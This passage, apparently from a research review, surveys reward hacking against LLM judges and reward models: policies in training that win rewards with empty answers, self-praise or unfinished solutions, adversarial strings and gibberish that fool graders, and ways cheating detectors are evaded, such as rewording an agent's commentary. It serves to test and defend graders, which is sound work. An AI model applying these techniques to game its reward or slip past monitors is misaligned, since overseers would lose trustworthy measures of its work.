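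Very different judges can also have the same success rate over many tries. After ordinary hardening, Omni-Judge accepted at least one of the 572 strings on 32% of questions. That could happen if every string had an independent 0.07% chance of being accepted on each question, or if one string worked on 32% of questions and the rest never did. An attacker who can try every string does equally well in both cases. A policy in training would gain almost nothing in the first case, but in the second it could earn a reward on about a third of its answers by repeating the one string that works. For training, the success rate of each manipulation therefore matters more than the rate for the whole collection.

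### Policies trained against hardened graders

Li and colleagues trained a policy against the judge Qwen3-30B before and after hardening, without giving the policy any attack strings. Each run had 500 steps and produced 8,000 answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Median wrong answers accepted per run | Mean |
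|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Unhardened | 5 of 10 | 168 | 655 |
| MATH | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 40 | 42 |
| GSM8K | Unhardened | 3 of 10 | 86 | 665 |
| GSM8K | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 17 | 27 |

The number of collapses is weak evidence on GSM8K. If three collapses fell at random among 20 runs, all three would land in the unhardened group about one time in ten. Two of the three collapsed runs also barely crossed the threshold, with 236 and 275 wrong answers accepted, while the third had 5,629. The full counts of accepted wrong answers are more convincing. Among the 100 possible pairs of an unhardened and a hardened run on each dataset, the hardened judge accepted fewer wrong answers in about 97 pairs on MATH and about 94 on GSM8K.

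The policy found the empty-answer exploit by itself, and empty answers made up 11,594 of the 13,190 wrong answers that the unhardened judge accepted across both sets of problems. The hardened judge accepted 74. Li and colleagues had hardened it with collected strings, so they count this as protection against an exploit outside the collection. But empty answers are fairly similar to the collected strings, many of which were also short responses without an answer.

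Training still went wrong in two of the ten hardened MATH runs, where the average answer shrank to under 30 words, compared with five of the unhardened runs. One unhardened run suggests how this can happen even when the judge rarely accepts the manipulation. The policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps but had switched to empty answers by step 170. If it continued until the end, it submitted about 5,300 empty answers, of which the judge accepted only about 200. When every response in a group gets the same score, the training algorithm doesn't reinforce any of them over the others, so the policy can keep submitting empty answers.

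The policy in these runs had 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the unhardened judge in three runs, and the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers. The larger policy solved more problems and relied less on manipulation. Li and colleagues didn't train it against the hardened judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well hardening holds up against a more capable policy.

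Results for two other judges, neither of them hardened, show how poorly a fixed collection of strings can predict what happens in training.

| Judge | MATH questions on which at least one string worked (%) | Result of training a policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | Collapse in 5 of 10 runs |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4 | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0.0 | Collapse in 5 of 5 runs |

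General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge sometimes supplied one itself and then approved the solution. About half of the 8,000 answers in each run were wrong answers that it accepted. The strings in the table came from searches of other models, so they were a weak test of this judge. When Li and colleagues tried ten manipulations designed for its instructions, at least one worked on 32% of MATH questions. But the policy got wrong answers accepted without any of these manipulations, by submitting unfinished solutions.

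The result for Omni-Judge was the opposite. The strings that fool it mostly contain special markers, which the small policy never wrote, and the judge rejected the policy's empty answers. Li and colleagues had hoped to compare ordinary and balanced hardening in training, but the experiment couldn't distinguish the two because even the undefended judge didn't collapse. The evidence that balanced hardening is better therefore comes entirely from tests with collected strings.

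Tamber and colleagues trained policies on general chat prompts, and their results favour hardening by a small margin. The policy and reward models were both Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and another language model compared the policies' responses on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two drift penalties, the evaluator preferred the policy trained on the moderately hardened reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained on the unhardened model 42.6% of the time. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

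These gains are modest, but they came from a kind of hardening that had failed to stop most deliberate edits to a smaller reward model. Very strong hardening worked about as well, even though it made the reward model slightly worse at predicting ordinary preferences. This suggests that the benefit came from resistance to manipulation rather than better judgement in general. Adv-RM's results also suggest this, since training could run longer before reward hacking set in. However, the evaluator in Tamber and colleagues' comparison was a language model and may share some of the reward models' errors.

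### Which biases a policy discovers, and how soon

Researchers can plant weaknesses to see which ones a policy finds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for this called CHERRL. One judge scores a response against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus. They date this to the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature have both passed set thresholds.

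They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four biases each. The policy discovered six of the eight.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | Health questions | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Specific format | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
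| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing phrases | Following instructions | Never | – |
| Specific format | Health questions | Never | – |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more or less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. With a ratio of 0.53, about 12% of successful responses would contain self-praise if 20% of unsuccessful ones did. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for good answers initially discourages features with a low ratio, so the policy takes longer to find the bonus.

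Within each task, the biases with higher odds ratios appeared earlier. With only three biases per task, the order would match in both tasks by chance one time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The odds ratio also doesn't reflect how often a feature occurs. Wang and colleagues think the policy missed two biases because the rewarded features were rare on those tasks. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first exploits the pattern with the highest exposure.

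The slowest biases to appear did the most damage. On an instruction-following test, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On health questions, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. A trial run of 300 steps would have ended before either self-praise bias appeared, so a developer planning a longer run can't conclude much from a short one that shows no bias.

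Many patterns may be too rare for a policy to find in any practical amount of training. Before planting anything, Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their policy, and only 19 fell into any of the 14 pattern families they studied. Even if a judge had accepted all such responses, they would have earned the policy fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. In the main runs, each pattern that took hold had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. At 0.03 rewards per step, reaching 234 would take 7,800 steps, although it would take less time if the policy started producing the pattern more often.

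But what a policy tends to produce changes during training, and so do the weaknesses it can find. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The more common pattern took hold first in all four runs. In three of them, the more accepted pattern later replaced it, despite starting with lower exposure than any pattern that took hold first in the main runs. Once most responses in a group earn the reward, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate has an advantage.

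The training recipe matters too. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy began to exploit a grader at very different times when the order of the prompts, the number of responses or the learning rate changed. With enough training, even a fairly weak policy can fool a much stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters learned patterns that fooled judges including GPT-4.1.

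### What deliberate searches found

When Li and colleagues searched their hardened judges again, 807 candidates failed on Qwen3-30B and all 50 failed on Omni-Judge. The Omni-Judge result doesn't show that hardening helped, because the same search method had barely worked on that judge before hardening. Of the 526 strings it found then, 491 contained a correct answer to one of the test questions, and each of the other 35 worked on only one question. On a third hardened judge, 18 of 685 candidates passed. Fifteen of them imitated part of the judge's instructions, one was a correct answer, and two exposed ordinary grading errors.

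At least one string from fresh searches of other models worked against the hardened Qwen3-30B on about 10% of questions (13% on MATH and 19% on GSM8K), compared with only 0.42% for the earlier test strings. The new test had about nine times as many tries, but if the strings were independent, that alone would have raised the rate only to about 4%, so the new strings were probably more effective too. Yet no policy collapsed when it trained on MATH or GSM8K against a judge hardened in the same way. This is the clearest case of a defense that held in training even though a determined attacker can get past it.

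The reverse can happen when the search has less freedom than the policy. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One of them, from the Qwen family, gives a solution the score of its worst step. A gradient-guided search tried to raise the scores of flawed solutions by inserting up to 100 tokens, but the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. However, a policy trained on the same model's scores learned to avoid errors by writing very little, and nothing of substance. Across the study, trained policies reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of competition problems.

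The results probably differ because the search had to keep the flawed steps, while the policy could leave them out. The policy's low accuracy is weaker evidence than its high scores, because competition problems are very hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Still, testing this reward model only with the search would have made it look robust.

Style changes are much closer to what a policy would write anyway. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) searched for edits that raise an answer's score without changing its content. Within 25 tries per answer, they succeeded more than 65% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a 9-point scale, depending on the judge. A common defense, which estimates the effect of simple features such as length and subtracts it from the score, made almost no difference. That defense had been fitted to known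 biases, and the search found others.

Some of these gains may be real, because an edit can make an answer clearer without changing its content. Some may be chance, because a judge whose scores vary at random will sometimes give one of 25 versions a higher score. But the edited answers transferred poorly between judges, which suggests that much of the gain came from each judge's quirks. The search needed little skill, since choosing the same kinds of edits at random worked nearly as well. In a simulated peer review, random edits raised one judge's average score from 5.67 to 7.31, and the search raised it to 7.63. A policy that already varies its style could probably discover such preferences without any deliberate search.

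### Would a policy ever write meaningless text?

The most extreme results come from text that no person would mistake for an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to find meaningless text that scores well. Their main target was a leading Llama-based reward model, which gave answers written by GPT-5 an average score of 17.5. In two versions of the attack, the meaningless text averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time. Random text averaged $-3.4$ and never outscored GPT-5's answer. The attacking model therefore had to find particular patterns, because the reward model doesn't give high scores to just any unfamiliar text.

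A policy is very unlikely to write such text by chance. A string of $n$ tokens with perplexity $P$ has probability $P^{-n}$. Li and colleagues found perplexities between 1 million and 100 million for strings from a gradient-guided search. At 1 million, a three-token string would appear once in $10^{18}$ responses. Li and colleagues' own strings had perplexities between 1 and 100, and at 10, a three-token string would appear once in 1,000 responses. Zhang and colleagues' text was up to 2,048 tokens long, so a policy would have to approach it gradually, with rewards along the way.

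Their attack used a fixed transformation, which ordinary training lacks, to turn everything the attacking model wrote into gibberish before the reward model saw it. The search therefore never had to move away from sensible answers. A normal policy starts with sensible answers that already score fairly well, and its first steps towards gibberish would probably lower its score. In one version of the attack, the finished text scored about 7 on average when cut to 1,792 tokens, which was most of its length, and scored above 30 only at full length.

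Zhang and colleagues also trained without a penalty on drift from the starting model. With the weaker of Tamber and colleagues' two penalties, $\beta = 0.01$, a drift of 2,630, or about 1.28 per token, would cancel the best attack's 26.3-point lead over GPT-5's answers. The penalty would therefore outweigh the lead unless the starting model gave each token a typical probability of at least 28%. Random tokens fall far short of that. Highly repetitive text might not, because language models predict repetition well, and much of the text in this study is repetitive. The penalty would make such attacks harder but might not prevent them.

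A policy can certainly produce cruder nonsense. In the unhardened run that Li and colleagues traced, some of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were meaningless fragments repeated dozens of times. The policy wrote them shortly before it settled on empty answers, with no transformation of its output and no attack strings to copy.

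## Testing a defense against manipulations it has not seen

People who expect defenses to fail against new manipulations should change their minds if hardened graders repeatedly withstand families of manipulations that were missing from their training, and then withstand a long search for manipulations that fool them. One good result wouldn't be enough, because the held-out family might be an easy one. People who trust varied training should become more doubtful if a grader trained on ten families does no better against an eleventh than a grader trained on the same number of examples from one family, or on the same number of ordinary answers.

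The case for better scoring rules rests partly on proofs, so experiments can test only the rest. The case would weaken if policies trained under such a rule moved their manipulation to parts of the score the rule doesn't cover and produced work no better than that of policies trained under an ordinary judge.

A convincing test of a defense takes six steps, and there are documented failures at each one. Completing all six doesn't prove that the defense is sound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe their checklist for image classifiers as neither necessary nor sufficient, and some of the strongest defenses they knew of didn't satisfy every item.

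### Write down the threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a grader, developers should state whether the attacker is a person or a policy in training, whether it can replace the whole answer or only add to it, how often it can submit, and whether it sees the score, the judge's instructions or the reference answer.

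Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Developers may keep something secret, such as hidden tests, but only if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from repeated submissions. The second condition is hard to meet when a policy submits thousands of answers.

A success rate means little unless we know where the manipulation was placed and how success was counted. When the manipulation was the entire response, Li and colleagues found at least one string that worked on 79% to 100% of questions for their general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges. When they added the strings to the end of a wrong solution instead, the average success rate was at most 23% for these judges, but 58% for Omni-Judge. They warn against treating the 79% to 100% range as an estimate of how often a policy would succeed.

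*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states a threat model for RobustJudge, its framework for testing language-model judges. The attacker controls only its own submission, can't change the judge's instructions, and doesn't adapt to the defense. Because of that last limit, the eight defenses tested would probably do worse in a public system that people can study.

### Split by mechanism, not by example

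If developers randomly split a collection that contains twenty paraphrases of one manipulation, nearly every test example will have a very similar example in the training data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in text that a model reads. It avoids such overlap by keeping all variants of an example on the same side of the split. Its splits are frozen, with checksums that would reveal any later change. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) directly measures the overlap between training and test data for prompt injection detectors.

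Keeping paraphrases of a manipulation on the same side of the split still tests a defense only on new examples of familiar mechanisms. To test it against a new family of manipulations, developers should write down which error in the grader each family exploits, group the families that exploit the same error, and hold out each group in turn. If they're unsure whether two families belong together, they should group them, since separating them could put the same mechanism on both sides of the split.

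A detector's performance can also depend on which dataset the test prompts come from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. One detector's AUC was 0.996 with ordinary random splits but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector could often find the right answer by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Recognizing the dataset can't explain the whole drop, because an average gap of 12.5 percentage points remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

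A defense can also work on families of attack that were held out of its training. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defends language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method strengthens or weakens some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It was trained on three families of prompt and tested on nine. With 30 training examples, half of them harmless, five models rejected an average of 96.6% of the harmful test prompts, up from 71.2% without the defense. With 120 examples, they rejected 99.1%. These models answer requests rather than grade work, but a grader's defense could be tested the same way.

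Five of the six unseen families use gradients to search for adversarial tokens, as one of the training families does, so they may not use new mechanisms. In the sixth, a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. One of the five models, OpenChat, rejected 30% of these rewritten prompts without the defense, 82% after training on 30 examples and 92% after training on 120. This is good evidence that the defense protects against a different kind of attack.

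These prompts were a static attack set, so they don't show what an attacker could find by working on the defended model. Obidov and colleagues tested this with two adaptive attacks, and the defense still helped considerably, raising the average rejection rate from 59.2% for undefended models to 85.2%. The drop from 96.6% to 85.2% doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive attacks, because the defense in this experiment was trained only on plain harmful requests and faced two attacks instead of nine.

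### Check for giveaways

A held-out family may share an accidental clue with the training data. For example, the manipulated records in *Terminal Wrench*, the collection of coding-agent records, came from agents that were told to cheat. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions of each record had an AUC of about 0.97, which it could achieve by recognizing the instruction to cheat. Language-model detectors that read the full records, including this instruction, had the same AUC, so their result is weak evidence that they recognized cheating. Without the instruction, their AUC was 0.95, but the share of manipulations they caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 62%.

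The creators had used a language model to remove explicit references to hacking from the agents' messages, but Belenky and colleagues still found signs of the assignment in 1,246 of 3,632 records. Their check was deliberately strict, so it may have flagged some records wrongly. They dropped all the flagged records and trained a small detector, with no task appearing in both the training and test sets. It had an AUC of 0.95 and caught 83% of manipulations at a 5% false-alarm rate. When they deleted the agents' commentary from the test records, it caught only 9%. A new detector trained without the commentary caught 23%. The first detector therefore relied heavily on what agents wrote about their work, which a policy could learn to change. In a small test, a language model reworded the commentary in 30 records that the detector had caught, and the detector then missed seven of them.

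Developers can test whether a detector relies on a giveaway, such as an instruction to cheat, by adding it to honest outputs. *Terminal Wrench* includes agents that were instructed to cheat but earned no reward by cheating. A language-model detector gave these agents a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for agents that never had the instruction. Belenky and colleagues excluded the instructed agents from their comparison with this detector because they considered it correct to flag the context. But flagging an agent that solved the task honestly is a false alarm, and a test should count it as one. Some of the suspicion may have been justified, since about half of the instructed agents earned no reward at all and may have tried to cheat and failed.

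### Search against the defended grader, with a stated budget

The search should target the complete grader that developers will use, including its instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues gave four judges a good reference translation and a poor one containing a manipulation. They varied the prompt template, which is the standard set of instructions around the two answers. The table shows how often the judges failed to prefer the reference when the manipulation imitated a completed task.

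| Judge | Plain template (%) | Arena-Hard template (%) | Google Vertex template (%) | Template tuned for robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 7B | 12.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 96.3 | 49.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 1.7 |

Developers who tested Llama with the Arena-Hard template would see no successful attacks, although the same model failed 73% of the time with another template. Li, Xu and colleagues tuned the last template on OpenChat, starting from Arena-Hard and using this same manipulation on one language pair. On other language pairs, the tuned template did much better than Arena-Hard with Qwen and Mistral, but slightly worse with Llama and clearly worse with OpenChat. These rates include mistakes that the judges would have made without an attack.

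Developers should report how many candidates the search tried per question, what access it had to the grader, and when it stopped. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that search limits can change which attack succeeds more often. An attack that rewrites the request could use up to 25 responses from the target model, and it succeeded on 64% of requests. An attack that puts the request in a fictional story used one response and succeeded on 32%. When both could use up to five responses, rewriting succeeded on 16% and the story on 66%. The change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

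Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success rate against the size of the change it makes to an image. A policy can rewrite its whole answer, so for graders it is more useful to plot success against the number of attempts. If the success rate is still rising when the allowed attempts run out, the final rate is not an upper limit.

A search can also fail because the search method is weak. Several of the optimization methods in RobustJudge lowered the judges' scores on average, after adjusting for changes in answer quality, while a fixed text that combined several manipulations raised the scores in 95% of cases. Carlini and colleagues' sanity checks would expose this problem, since an attack adapted to a grader should do better than any fixed one. The search should also work on an undefended grader. To break thirteen defenses against adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues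 first read each paper for reasons the defense might fail, then designed their attacks around those reasons.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested a commercial judge from Alibaba Cloud, and their results show why one failed search isn't enough to establish that a judge resists manipulation. Fixed manipulations barely changed the judge's scores, and a search guided by those scores produced no stable gain. But when they then added long irrelevant text to one flawed response, its overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the text. This result comes from a single response, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

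### How to read zero successes

Suppose a search makes $n$ independent attempts, each with the same probability $p$ of success. The probability that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value for which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Li and colleagues searched again for manipulations that would fool their hardened judges. All 50 candidates failed on one judge, and all 807 failed on the other. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore 5.8% for the first judge and 0.37% for the second. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same bounds.

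These bounds assume that the attempts were independent, which is doubtful here. Li and colleagues' search method builds longer strings by extending shorter ones, so many of the 807 candidates were probably similar. If they provided only as much evidence as 50 independent attempts, the bound would again be 5.8%.

Both bounds apply only to this search, because $p$ is the success rate of the candidates it produces. Strings from searches of other models fooled the same two judges on 12% and 10% of questions. These results do not contradict the bounds, because that test used 3,954 strings per question. If the strings were independent, an average success rate of about 1 in 37,000 per string would be enough to fool a judge on 10% of questions.

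Running more random tests is a slow way to find rare failures. In Carlini and colleagues' example, a system fails once in a billion tries, so a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. A directed search might find it quickly.

### Measure the harm to honest outputs

Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch with a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. With 30 training examples, the fine-tuned OpenChat model rejected 99.95% of attack prompts but responded helpfully to only 1.2% of ordinary requests, down from 99.4%. With AttentionSwitch, OpenChat rejected 91.6% of attack prompts and responded helpfully to 98.2% of ordinary requests.

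Li, Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in defenses for judges. Re-tokenization reduced the attack success rate from about 60% to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the judge's usefulness on honest outputs, measured by how little its scores changed.

They also combined remaining attack success and lost usefulness into one risk score, with equal weights. Putting markers around the answer ranked second among the eight defenses on this score, even though attacks succeeded slightly more often with the markers than without them. The markers ranked well because they did so little harm to honest outputs. Developers should therefore report protection and harm separately and, for a detector, report both at several thresholds.

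The test should include honest outputs that resemble manipulations. Obidov and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about shooting a goal in football. Undefended models refused 8.6% of them. Models with AttentionSwitch refused 10.1% after training on 30 examples and 13.0% after training on 120. A judge defended against very short manipulated answers needs a similar test with short correct answers.

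### Train a policy and check its work independently

A policy may find a manipulation that was neither collected beforehand nor found by the search. General-Verifier rejected nearly every collected string, yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. Developers should therefore train several policies against the hardened grader, and several against the unhardened one for comparison.

The bound for zero successes also applies to training runs. Li and colleagues saw no collapse in ten runs on MATH with their hardened judge, which is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs without a collapse. Few developers could afford that many runs, so they should also count how many wrong answers the grader accepts in each run, as Li and colleagues did.

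This count requires a way to identify wrong answers without relying on the grader that supplied the reward. If that grader also measures the final quality, a policy that exploits its errors will appear to have improved. Nguyen and colleagues' jailbreak study had a related problem because it used Qwen3-30B to write persuasive requests for one attack, guide the search in another, and judge whether each attack succeeded.

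| Attack | Role of Qwen3-30B in the attack | Success according to Qwen3-30B (%) | Success according to a separate classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive requests | Wrote the requests | 52.7 | 6.7 |
| Guided search | Judged each attempt | 20.7 | 46.0 |

The persuasive requests ranked first of the eight attacks when Qwen3-30B was the judge. The model's double role may have inflated that result, but the guided search shows the opposite pattern, so the double role doesn't explain both differences. The two evaluators may apply different criteria for success. Nguyen and colleagues disclose the double role and recommend a separate evaluator for the final results.

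An independent evaluator can still be wrong. A check that only looked for refusal phrases put the success rate of attacks in less common languages at 96.0%, while Qwen3-30B put it at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Li and colleagues' check was independent of their judge but fairly loose. It counted a solution as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the text. A short answer such as "3" can easily appear in a wrong solution, so the judge may have accepted more wrong answers than they report. For maths, it would be safer to compare only the final answer with the reference and have people read a random sample of the accepted solutions.

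### A report card for an invented judge

Suppose a team trains a maths judge, which compares responses with a reference answer, to resist three families of manipulation. It holds out a fourth, in which a wrong solution includes a statement that its author has checked it. The threat model covers a policy that can write up to 1,000 tokens and gets only its reward as feedback, and a person who knows the defense and can submit 1,000 candidates per question.

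| Test | Before hardening | After hardening | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 new wordings of the three training families | 45% accepted | 0.5% accepted | The judge resists new wording of these families |
| 1,000 manipulations from the held-out family | 30% accepted | 12% accepted | Some protection carries over to this family |
| Word-count classifier trained on the three families and tested on the fourth | – | AUC 0.53 | Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain that protection |
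| Search on 200 questions, 10 candidates each | Works on 40% | Works on 4% | Hardening helps against a short search of this kind |
| Same search, 1,000 candidates each | Works on 96% | Works on 47% | A persistent attacker can fool the judge on about half of questions |
| 1,000 correct full solutions | 98% accepted | 97% accepted | Hardening does little harm to full solutions |
| 500 correct one-line answers | 96% accepted | 81% accepted | Hardening harms short honest answers |
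| Five training runs of 500 steps | 3 collapse | None collapse | For this policy and run length, a collapse rate above 45% is unlikely |
| People read 1,000 accepted answers from those runs | 310 wrong | 12 wrong | About 1% of the answers rewarded in these runs were wrong |

The team can claim some protection against one new family, but not against new families in general. Repeating the experiment while holding out each of the other families in turn would show whether the fourth was unusually easy to defend against.

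The search had a success rate of 4% with 10 candidates and 47% with 1,000. If all questions were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the first rate would imply 98% with 1,000 candidates. The judge is therefore probably much more reliable on some questions than on others, and the team should find out what the vulnerable questions have in common. The team also can't treat 47% as a maximum, because a longer or different search might succeed more often.

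The loss on one-line answers could affect training even if no policy collapses. A policy would get less reward for a short correct answer than for a long one, so it would learn to write more than the task needs.

On this evidence, the team could reasonably use the judge to train similar policies for about 500 steps, as long as people keep reading samples of the accepted answers. It shouldn't use the judge for a public competition in which entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores. If the team changes the judge's instructions, it should repeat the tests before relying on these figures.
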